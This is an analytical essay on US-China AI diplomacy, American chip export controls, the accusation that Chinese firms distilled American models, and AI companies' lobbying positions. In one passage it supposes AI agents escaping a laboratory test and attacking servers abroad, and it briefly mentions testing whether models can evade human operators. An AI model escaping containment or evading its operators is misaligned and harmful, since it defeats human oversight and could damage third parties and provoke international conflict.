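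The scientists' proposals are far more specific than anything their governments have signed. But the scientists cannot commit anyone to them, and governments sometimes treat the scientists' institutions as threats. Zhang Hongjiang signed as chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2025. The United States and its partners also left Chinese institutions out of their international network of AI safety institutes.

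### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed "AI safety in parallel", the model of cooperation closest to what the two governments have tried. Each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and experts would meet to compare methods and learn how the other side was dealing with the same risks. Sheehan considers binding agreements a bonus, and probably out of reach for now.

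At such a meeting, American experts might explain how they test whether a model can help design a new pathogen or evade a human operator. Chinese experts might describe their own tests, or how their government registers models. Each side could then improve its own procedures without having to reveal a model's weights or let an inspector into a laboratory.

Experts could give away too much, since knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If it makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks the United States should probably want even an adversary to use it. If direct technical exchanges seem too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead. Gains in safety and capability are hard to measure, so officials would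 have to rely heavily on judgement.

Sheehan thinks the two sides can learn about each other without trusting each other. An American can't just take a Chinese official's word that he takes a risk very seriously, but a few hours of detailed questions will often reveal whether anyone in the Chinese delegation has thought about it. In the earlier calculation, this knowledge could matter a great deal, because a country that sees its rival being careful is freer to be careful too. It could also backfire if the meeting revealed that the rival had done nothing.

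Sheehan also thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials offer safety measures in return for looser chip controls, because he believes nobody does safety well as a half-hearted concession. This keeps the talks focused on the hazard but leaves the United States with little to offer in exchange for a joint slowdown. He concedes that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

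### What the two governments have agreed

The official record is short enough to fit in a table.

| Date and place | What they agreed | Form | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | Frontier AI carries serious risks that call for international cooperation | Joint declaration with 27 other signatories | Binding limits, inspections |
| May 2024, Geneva | Nothing, though officials discussed AI risks | Government talks without a joint statement | Any shared commitment |
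| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Each government's account of a meeting between Biden and Xi | Verification, limits on AI in other weapons |
| May 2026, Beijing | To hold a government dialogue on AI | Agreement between Trump and Xi | Date, agenda |
| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Separate written texts, nearly identical | What counts as an incident, what to report |
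| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans should take part in any military decision made with AI | Bessent's spoken account | A written text, verification |

In the Bletchley declaration, China officially accepted that "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" could pose substantial risks, a concern many Americans think it ignores. But the consensus was fragile. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, China did not join the governments' statement, although Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

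The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the clearest limit on the use of AI that the two governments have put in writing. It was probably easy to agree to, since neither had an obvious reason to let a computer start a nuclear war. But Rendall and his colleagues think automating a launch might tempt a weaker state that was losing ground, and they point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

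Trump and Xi revived the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Four days after the summit, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that they had agreed on a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but named no specific hazard. The White House said in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit that the two countries wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The AI talks became part of that wider effort.

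The two governments assigned the AI dialogue to their trade negotiators. According to a Fudan University analysis citing Reuters, they did so because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. The analysis predicted that the dialogue would lean towards trade and export controls, the mixture Sheehan warned against. The first exchange, in September, was part of trade consultations. Xinhua described it as candid, in-depth and constructive (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*).

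A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's new name for the technology. China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026".

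These differences in wording are minor compared with what both governments left undefined. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The Americans had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Michael Kratsios soon repeated the administration's objection to global rules, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

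Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes the passage in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The exchange Bessent described closely resembles Sheehan's proposal, but he was stating what the United States expected and announced no new commitment by China.

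Six days later the incident channel was still not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that the two sides had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The United States and nine partners in Pax Silica had just signed the supply-chain accord, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, replied that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, but she confirmed that preparations for the leaders' meeting were continuing.

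Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, apparently the two governments' latest meeting on AI. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, because it could cover drones, cyberattacks and conventional missiles. Xinhua's vaguer account quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", but that passage did not mention military decisions. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that the leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability".

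### Whether the talks make anyone safer

The two governments have no way to verify most of these promises, since neither can inspect the other's military software. But an agreement needs checking mainly when one side would gain by secretly breaking it. Each country has its own reasons to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and exchanging testing methods requires hardly any checking.

The Shenzhen understanding is more vulnerable because an army that lets drones choose targets may beat one that waits for an officer to choose them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He supported what Trump and Xi had said, but wanted clear limits on which decisions humans must make. The phrase "always involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer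 turned the system on a week earlier.

A joint slowdown would be the hardest agreement to enforce, as Amodei's ranking suggests. Rendall and his colleagues say it is unclear whether such an agreement would be verifiable and whether governments would accept the monitoring. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit for some years by counting chips in large data centres, but probably not permanently.

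The two governments have not agreed to anything that limits how fast anyone develops AI. They have not capped training runs, restricted recursive self-improvement or set a level of capability at which developers must stop. For people who think the pace is the main danger, the talks so far have failed to address the main problem. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, the man behind the "AI War" advertisement and now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

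Defenders of modest talks can answer that no government has imposed such a limit on its own companies, so the two governments could hardly have agreed on one together. A working incident channel would also be useful at any pace of AI development. If AI agents escaped from a test at an American laboratory and began attacking servers in Shanghai, Chinese analysts would see an attack coming from the United States. American officials could limit the damage and discourage retaliation by promptly explaining that it was an accident and sending a list of network addresses to block. Officials in Beijing might suspect a lie, but they could quickly check whether the addresses were right.

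The talks may also serve diplomacy more than safety. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in May, the White House announced it in September, and Bessent called it new in November, so officials have presented the same dialogue as good news three times. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Trade negotiators may also be tempted to trade safety measures for tariff concessions or chip licences.

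But diplomacy and safety can overlap. If the AI talks help the two countries get along better, they may reduce the danger of war that Rendall and his colleagues describe, even if nobody learns how to test a model from them. The two militaries have a more developed arrangement, with written rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Their officers met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit to review a year of practice under those rules. A similar arrangement for AI would need a definition of an incident, people on both sides available at any hour, and a regular review. By mid-November the governments had announced none of these.

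## Do American controls follow risk or trade?

An American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires a licence before data centres abroad can rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Ten days earlier, the agency that issued the rule had postponed another control on Chinese companies for two months because Washington and Beijing had extended a trade truce. The rule's timing suggests that American officials protect security even when this makes diplomacy harder, though the postponement suggests they will set security aside if China offers enough in return.

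The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also helps American companies sell abroad.

### The first chip limits

The United States said its October 2022 controls were meant to keep China from using American technology to strengthen its military and surveillance. According to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, the controls restricted not only AI chips but also supplies to Chinese chip factories and supercomputers. They also barred Americans anywhere from helping certain Chinese factories, even with goods that American law did not otherwise control.

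BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. But the 2022 rule applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia slowed this data exchange and kept selling to China. According to Jin and colleagues, DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on one of these modified chips, the H800.

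BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection speed from the test. It also limited "performance density", or computing power per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips instead. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) notes that the revision also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and that officials would by default deny any licence for China.

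The chip limits fit the stated hazard fairly well, since a military that wants to train large models needs many fast chips. Their scope is harder to defend, because the rules covered every buyer in China and much of its chip industry. Biden's officials argued that they could not separate civilian buyers from military ones because Chinese companies share technology with the army. That is a good reason to distrust a buyer's promise that a supercomputer is for civilian use, but a weaker reason to hold back a whole industry.

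Some American officials openly wanted to do more than keep chips from the Chinese military. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, told CNBC in 2021 that slowing China's rate of innovation would require working with Europe. Three weeks before the 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan said that being a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Chinese critics who call the controls containment can cite Sullivan, but they cannot also claim that the United States hid this aim.

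The Biden administration did pass the other tests. American companies lost sales, the government collected no money, and Raimondo told Chinese officials in 2023 that she would not negotiate over national security.

### A framework that nobody enforced

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country. It let 18 close partners buy freely, kept the ban on China, and limited how much computing power most other countries could buy. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

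The framework's stated purpose was to stop China from getting chips through third countries or stealing powerful models stored there. Its rules only partly fit that purpose. Poland and Switzerland faced limits, although neither was a known smuggling route. American cloud companies that wanted the broadest permission had to keep at least half of their controlled computing power in the United States, which made theft harder but also kept a valuable industry at home.

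The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, arguing that the framework would stifle innovation and offend friendly countries. BIS formally repealed it in the rental rule of November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the repeal also removed the control on model weights.

The control on weights was the part of American export law that came closest to treating an AI model itself as dangerous, and it applied to American developers. The case for guarding weights had grown stronger since January 2025, because Mythos Preview could break into computers that earlier models could not. BIS removed the control anyway, which is hard to explain as a response to growing risk. The practical loss is probably small, since American companies do not ship the weights of their best closed models to China and a licence requirement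 would not stop thieves.

### Chips as part of a trade deal

The H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,400, roughly half the 2022 limit. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip there, because buyers might use it in a supercomputer. The concern was plausible, since the H20 has fast memory and runs trained models well. About three months later the administration said it would let sales resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

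The H20 had not changed in those three months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal by saying, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," meaning the rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers buy from China. He also argued for getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. That strategy is coherent, because programmers who build on Nvidia's chips have less reason to help Huawei improve its own, but it is an industrial strategy and does not address the government's April concern about supercomputers.

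In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such chip sales in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a rule for collecting the money, and critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The payments do nothing to keep chips out of military supercomputers, and they give the government a financial reason to approve sales, so the arrangement fails both the cost test and the trade test.

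The ownership rule is an even clearer trade. American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist. A listed company could get around this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China tightened its own controls on rare earths ten days later.

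Within weeks Washington suspended the rule for a year, leaving the loophole open, in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. China extended a matching concession for two months, letting exporters apply to sell goods with military uses to 16 American entities it had blacklisted, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

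The trade shows only that American officials thought a shortage of rare earths was worse than the loophole, and they may still have believed in the rule.

### The H200 licences

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the sales. A BIS rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Sellers had to show that American customers had enough chips, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export. Bringing the chips to the United States for testing also avoided the constitutional ban on export taxes, because the government could collect its 25 percent as a tariff when chips made in Taiwan entered the country.

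The new rule allowed licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, almost seven times that of the H20, which the government had called a supercomputer risk nine months earlier. AMD's MI325X reaches about 20,900, so officials seem to have chosen the limit to fit products they had already decided to approve. They could reply that China still could not buy the much better chips Nvidia had by then. But that means staying a couple of generations ahead, an approach Sullivan had rejected in 2022.

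BIS told the Associated Press that the January rule imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. The list of approved buyers casts doubt on how strict these requirements were. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number sellers had requested. According to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, these approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Defense Department has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military, the hazard that originally prompted the controls.

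Another approved buyer, New Matrix, had an address in an industrial park near Beijing. New York Times reporters found the building empty, and two analysts told them the company might be a front for a blacklisted investment firm, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

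If every approved chip sold for an illustrative price of $25,000, sales would total about $22 billion and the government's share would be $5.5 billion. But Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, as reported by Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. China's pressure on companies to buy domestic chips probably helps explain this. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it still had approvals.

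### The rule against renting

Chinese companies could use advanced chips without importing them. As Washington tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule forbade exports "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention rental.

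BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered rental all along, which would mean that BIS let a known violation continue for three years. This position is hard to accept because BIS's earlier guidance said that a provider of computing power was not exporting anything. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance and notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

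The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China access to more than 12 million TPP. An H200 is rated at 15,800 TPP, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, so the rule would cover a training run of that size but not most ordinary business customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several small sites. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies.

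BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule fits that reason better than most of the earlier decisions fit theirs, since a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips its developer owns. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for users, which is also sensible if the worry is frontier models.

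Other parts of the rule favour American companies. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. But most shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore expand more easily than a Malaysian one. There is also a security argument for the exemption, because Washington can investigate an American company more easily.

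The rule was costly for American chip sellers, and Washington imposed it just before a summit where it might have offered to withhold the rule. Both facts support a security motive. But domestic pressure was strong, and an administration that cared only about appearances might have issued the same rule that week. Chinese companies had used Nvidia chips through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under American investigation for possibly diverting chips to China, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after news of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence reportedly suspects of spying for China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight.

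### Promoting American AI abroad

The Trump administration was promoting some exports while restricting others. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government can support the packages it selects with diplomacy, loans and guarantees. The order's stated aims include spreading American technology and standards and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

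This is industrial policy, and Trump presented it as such. It resembles Xi's offer to the BRICS countries, except that the American packages rely more on products that customers must keep paying for. The programme's main justification is commercial and strategic, so safety is not a pretext for it. But the programme and the controls can conflict. The United Arab Emirates is an obvious customer for a large American data centre, yet under the November rule most shipments of advanced chips there need a licence. In its announcement, BIS promised both to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and to keep sensitive technology from those who might threaten the United States.

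The table applies the tests of fit, cost and trade to each decision.

| Decision | Fit with the stated hazard | Cost to the American side | Traded for something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits, 2022–2023 | Good for AI chips, loose for chipmaking | Lost sales | No |
| Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Partial, since it limited many friendly countries | Expected loss of sales and goodwill | No, but the next administration dropped it |
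| H20 ban, April 2025 | Plausible | Multibillion-dollar charge for Nvidia | Yes, in talks over magnets |
| H20 sales for a 15% share | None | A gain for the government | Yes, for revenue |
| H200 licences, January 2026 | Poor, given the approved buyers | A gain for the government and sellers | Yes, for 25% |
| Ownership rule, September 2025 | Good | More checks for exporters | Yes, for rare earths |
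| Rental rule, November 2026 | Good, with favourable terms for American firms | Lost sales | No sign of it by the end of November |
| AI Exports Program, July 2025 | No safety hazard claimed | Public loans and guarantees | Commercial from the start |

### The distillation accusation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

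According to the agencies, a developer who cannot open an account from China buys access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The developer spreads its questions over many paid accounts so that none exceeds its limit, and software switches to another route when an American company blocks one. Where possible, the developer also collects the written reasoning that leads up to the answers.

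The published evidence against each company is mostly lists of American models, the skills the company copied and approximate dates. Some of it is specific, such as the claim that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But parts of the DeepSeek list cannot be right as written. The agencies state that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train V3 and R1. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek had released V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates would still be wrong.

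The Moonshot list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence allowing almost any use, so distilling it does not extract anything secret. The agencies called DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data, although DeepSeek's technical report had stated that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research.

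These mistakes are a good reason not to accept every detail, but they do not refute the main accusation, which the agencies may have based on company records or intelligence that they could not publish. The claim that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy also seems exaggerated. ChinaTalk estimated that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any copying, and a country in that position would still have capable developers of its own.

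The agencies gave competition as a reason for acting. They wrote that distillation was "threatening U.S. technological leadership", and Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, warned of campaigns that "threaten to close the gap", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A narrower safety argument is that a copied model may have the original's dangerous skills without its safeguards. That would justify guarding hacking or biology skills more closely than customer service, but the agencies listed both coding and customer service among the skills the companies had copied.

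They advised American companies to watch for signs of distillation, such as round-the-clock use, and to give suspected distillers shallower or subtly altered answers without telling them. This might work, but an honest business's automated software can also run day and night, and that business could end up paying for worse answers without knowing why.

China's Commerce Ministry replied on 9 September that the accusation was groundless and that distillation was a neutral technique used throughout the industry. It noted that American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models extensively. It accused Washington of using security agencies to serve private companies, and said those companies were abusing their market power by restricting where customers could use their models. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* gives much of the text in English. The line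 about "technological hegemony in AI" cannot have been a reply to Amodei's essay, which appeared three days later.

The charge of double standards is only partly fair, because Chinese developers publish their models and usually consent to others building on them, while American companies sell access to closed models under terms that forbid such copying. The ministry's objection to the agencies' role is stronger, since breaking a company's terms of use is ordinarily a matter for that company and the courts. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

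### What the controls have achieved

Whether the controls work is a separate question from why officials adopted them, because officials can sincerely mean a control to reduce risk and see it fail, or use safety as a pretext for a trade advantage and still keep a dangerous chip from an army.

The controls must account for some of China's 16-fold shortage of computing power, but the gap alone does not show how much, because American companies have also invested much more. Chinese companies also use rented and smuggled chips, which do not appear in a count of what China owns. Renting was legal or nearly legal until November 2026.

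In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is enough to supply several leading laboratories, but it is less than a sixth of the number of chips that BIS had approved for sale by May 2026. If companies had delivered all the approved chips, licensing would have supplied far more computing power than a year of smuggling.

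Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. BIS later approved more than four times that number of H200-class chips. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, though a low estimate also helps Nvidia's argument that Huawei could not yet replace its chips. Limits on chipmaking machines are probably one reason for Huawei's low output, but Jin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that American restrictions encouraged Chinese substitutes.

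The controls' effect on model quality is the hardest to judge. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and DeepSeek could buy it legally until the 2023 revision took effect, so DeepSeek's success does not prove, as many people thought, that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was restrictions on advanced chips, not money. China's fairly steady lag could mean that the controls do very little, or that they hold China back about as much as copying and cheaper methods help it.

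A better test would compare similar Chinese laboratories with and without access to restricted chips, but laboratories hide how many chips they have.

### Officials who disagreed

The shifts in policy may reflect different people getting their way. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, while Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to depend on American chips. Trump wanted a trade deal and a share of the revenue. The combined result could look inconsistent even if none of them was hiding a motive.

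Events in November 2026 provide unusually good evidence for this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on CNBC that his department, the State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen". The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) called this an unusually public rebuke. The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* cited an Axios report that Trump had authorised a crackdown on diverted chips three times that year and that Lutnick had repeatedly obstructed it. Two days after Bessent's interview, BIS announced the rental rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took the phrase as a sign of the split, since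 an agency does not usually say that others wrote its rule.

Disagreement does not explain everything, because Bessent himself supported both leniency and tougher action. In September he announced that Washington would extend the trade truce that kept the ownership rule suspended, but in November he demanded tougher action against Megaspeed. He also said Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s", although the administration had been licensing H200s since January. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, so his statement is defensible only if memory is ignored. A day after the Shenzhen summit, he said no further restrictions on older chips were needed.

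The truce also seems to have affected the trade blacklist, known as the Entity List. By mid-November 2026, BIS had added nobody to it since October 2025, the month of the truce. That was the longest such gap in more than a decade. Reuters reported in June that the administration had held off listing DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Lutnick's resistance may explain part of the delay. But if Trump had wanted those companies listed, he could have overruled his commerce secretary, as he eventually did over rental.

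Under Biden, officials defined the risk broadly and kept the controls out of trade talks. Under Trump, security officials have won some decisions, but the administration has repeatedly treated controls as something it could sell or suspend. More evidence may come soon, because negotiators will be discussing rare earths while BIS considers whether to change its newest control, the rental rule. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and public comment on the rule closes on 19 January.

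## Do companies' safety proposals follow their commercial interests?

Chamath Palihapitiya, the investor who moved his team's work to a Chinese open-weight model, made much the same complaint about Amodei's September essay as Chinese state media did. In a post that the BBC reported and Global Times quoted, he wrote that the essay argued for stopping open source and would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Liu Shaoshan, the robotics researcher in Shenzhen, told Global Times that a company can gain from alarm because once people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, its makers look like "strategic infrastructure", which raises barriers to competitors and increases their own valuation.

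The same suspicion applies to companies that oppose safety rules, and several companies on each side have put their wishes in writing.

### Four replies to the White House

In February 2025 the White House science office asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta replied by mid-March.

OpenAI (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would keep the federal government informed about AI's risks and capabilities. In return, they would get protection from liability and from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI cited SB 1047 as an example of such a law, although California's governor had vetoed the bill six months earlier. OpenAI also counted 781 state AI bills and argued that such laws helped China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

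OpenAI also cited China in its argument about copyright. If Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". The New York Times was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, so a government declaration that training on copyrighted work was fair use might have helped the company in court. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known. (The article's author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic.) Another OpenAI proposal would have sped up security approval for AI products sold to federal agencies. One suggested criterion was that the seller have its own model among the top 20 on a recognised test, which OpenAI could easily meet.

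Anthropic (2025) asked for more restrictions, mostly on others. It wanted Washington to control exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and to lower the limit on H100 chips that most countries could order without review, which was then 1,700 chips, or about $40 million worth. It also wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It wrote that the law should require developers like Anthropic to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. Its Chinese example was DeepSeek's R1, which had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons even when the malicious intent was clear. Anthropic conceded that R1 itself did not have dangerous capabilities.

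Other parts of Anthropic's submission had little to do with safety. The company asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. It also asked the administration to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it, which would create a very large market for Anthropic's products.

Google complained in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) that AI policy had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It said the AI Diffusion Framework overburdened American cloud providers such as itself, and it wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. It also cited China in arguing to keep a procedure for challenging patents that officials had granted by mistake, because the number of new American patents with Chinese owners had grown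 by more than 30 percent in a year.

Meta spent most of its submission defending open-weight models, according to Platformer. It argued that export controls on them would keep the United States from competing and let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard.

Platformer counted the word "safety" once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and not at all in Meta's. OpenAI's actually contains at least three uses, but two are in a passage about promoting American companies' interests in standards bodies and encouraging "pro-growth" rules abroad. Anthropic used the word mainly in the names of institutes. Platformer suggests Anthropic was presenting its concerns as national security issues to an administration that had little patience for safety.

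The four companies drew very different policies from competition with China, and each company's version suited its business.

### Where business models fail to predict

The table compares what one might expect from each company's business with what it has asked for.

| Company | Main business | What its interest predicts | What it has asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Few limits on chip sales, many free models that need chips | Both |
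| Meta | Advertising; it also publishes some model weights | No limits on publishing weights | No export controls on open-weight models |
| Google | Advertising, cloud services and closed models | Fewer burdens on cloud exports, one federal rule | Both, and no liability for customers' misuse |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Weaker Chinese rivals, light rules at home | Chip controls and relief from state laws, but also support for open models |
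| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Weaker Chinese rivals, light rules at home | Tighter chip controls, but also government testing that could become compulsory |

Nvidia and Meta best fit the pattern of companies' safety proposals following their commercial interests. In August 2026, Meta released new open-weight models while Mark Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that he said benefited "foreign labs" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

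Chip controls benefit Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors and perhaps by leaving more chips for American buyers like itself. OpenAI sells nearly the same product and gains in the same ways, but the two companies asked for different policies in March 2025. OpenAI wanted more countries to be able to buy American chips without a cap, and it wanted bans on Huawei chips and some Chinese models, which many people took as a dig at DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic wanted tighter limits on those countries' chip purchases. Selling closed models evidently does not commit a company to one policy, though OpenAI may have had more to gain from data centres abroad.

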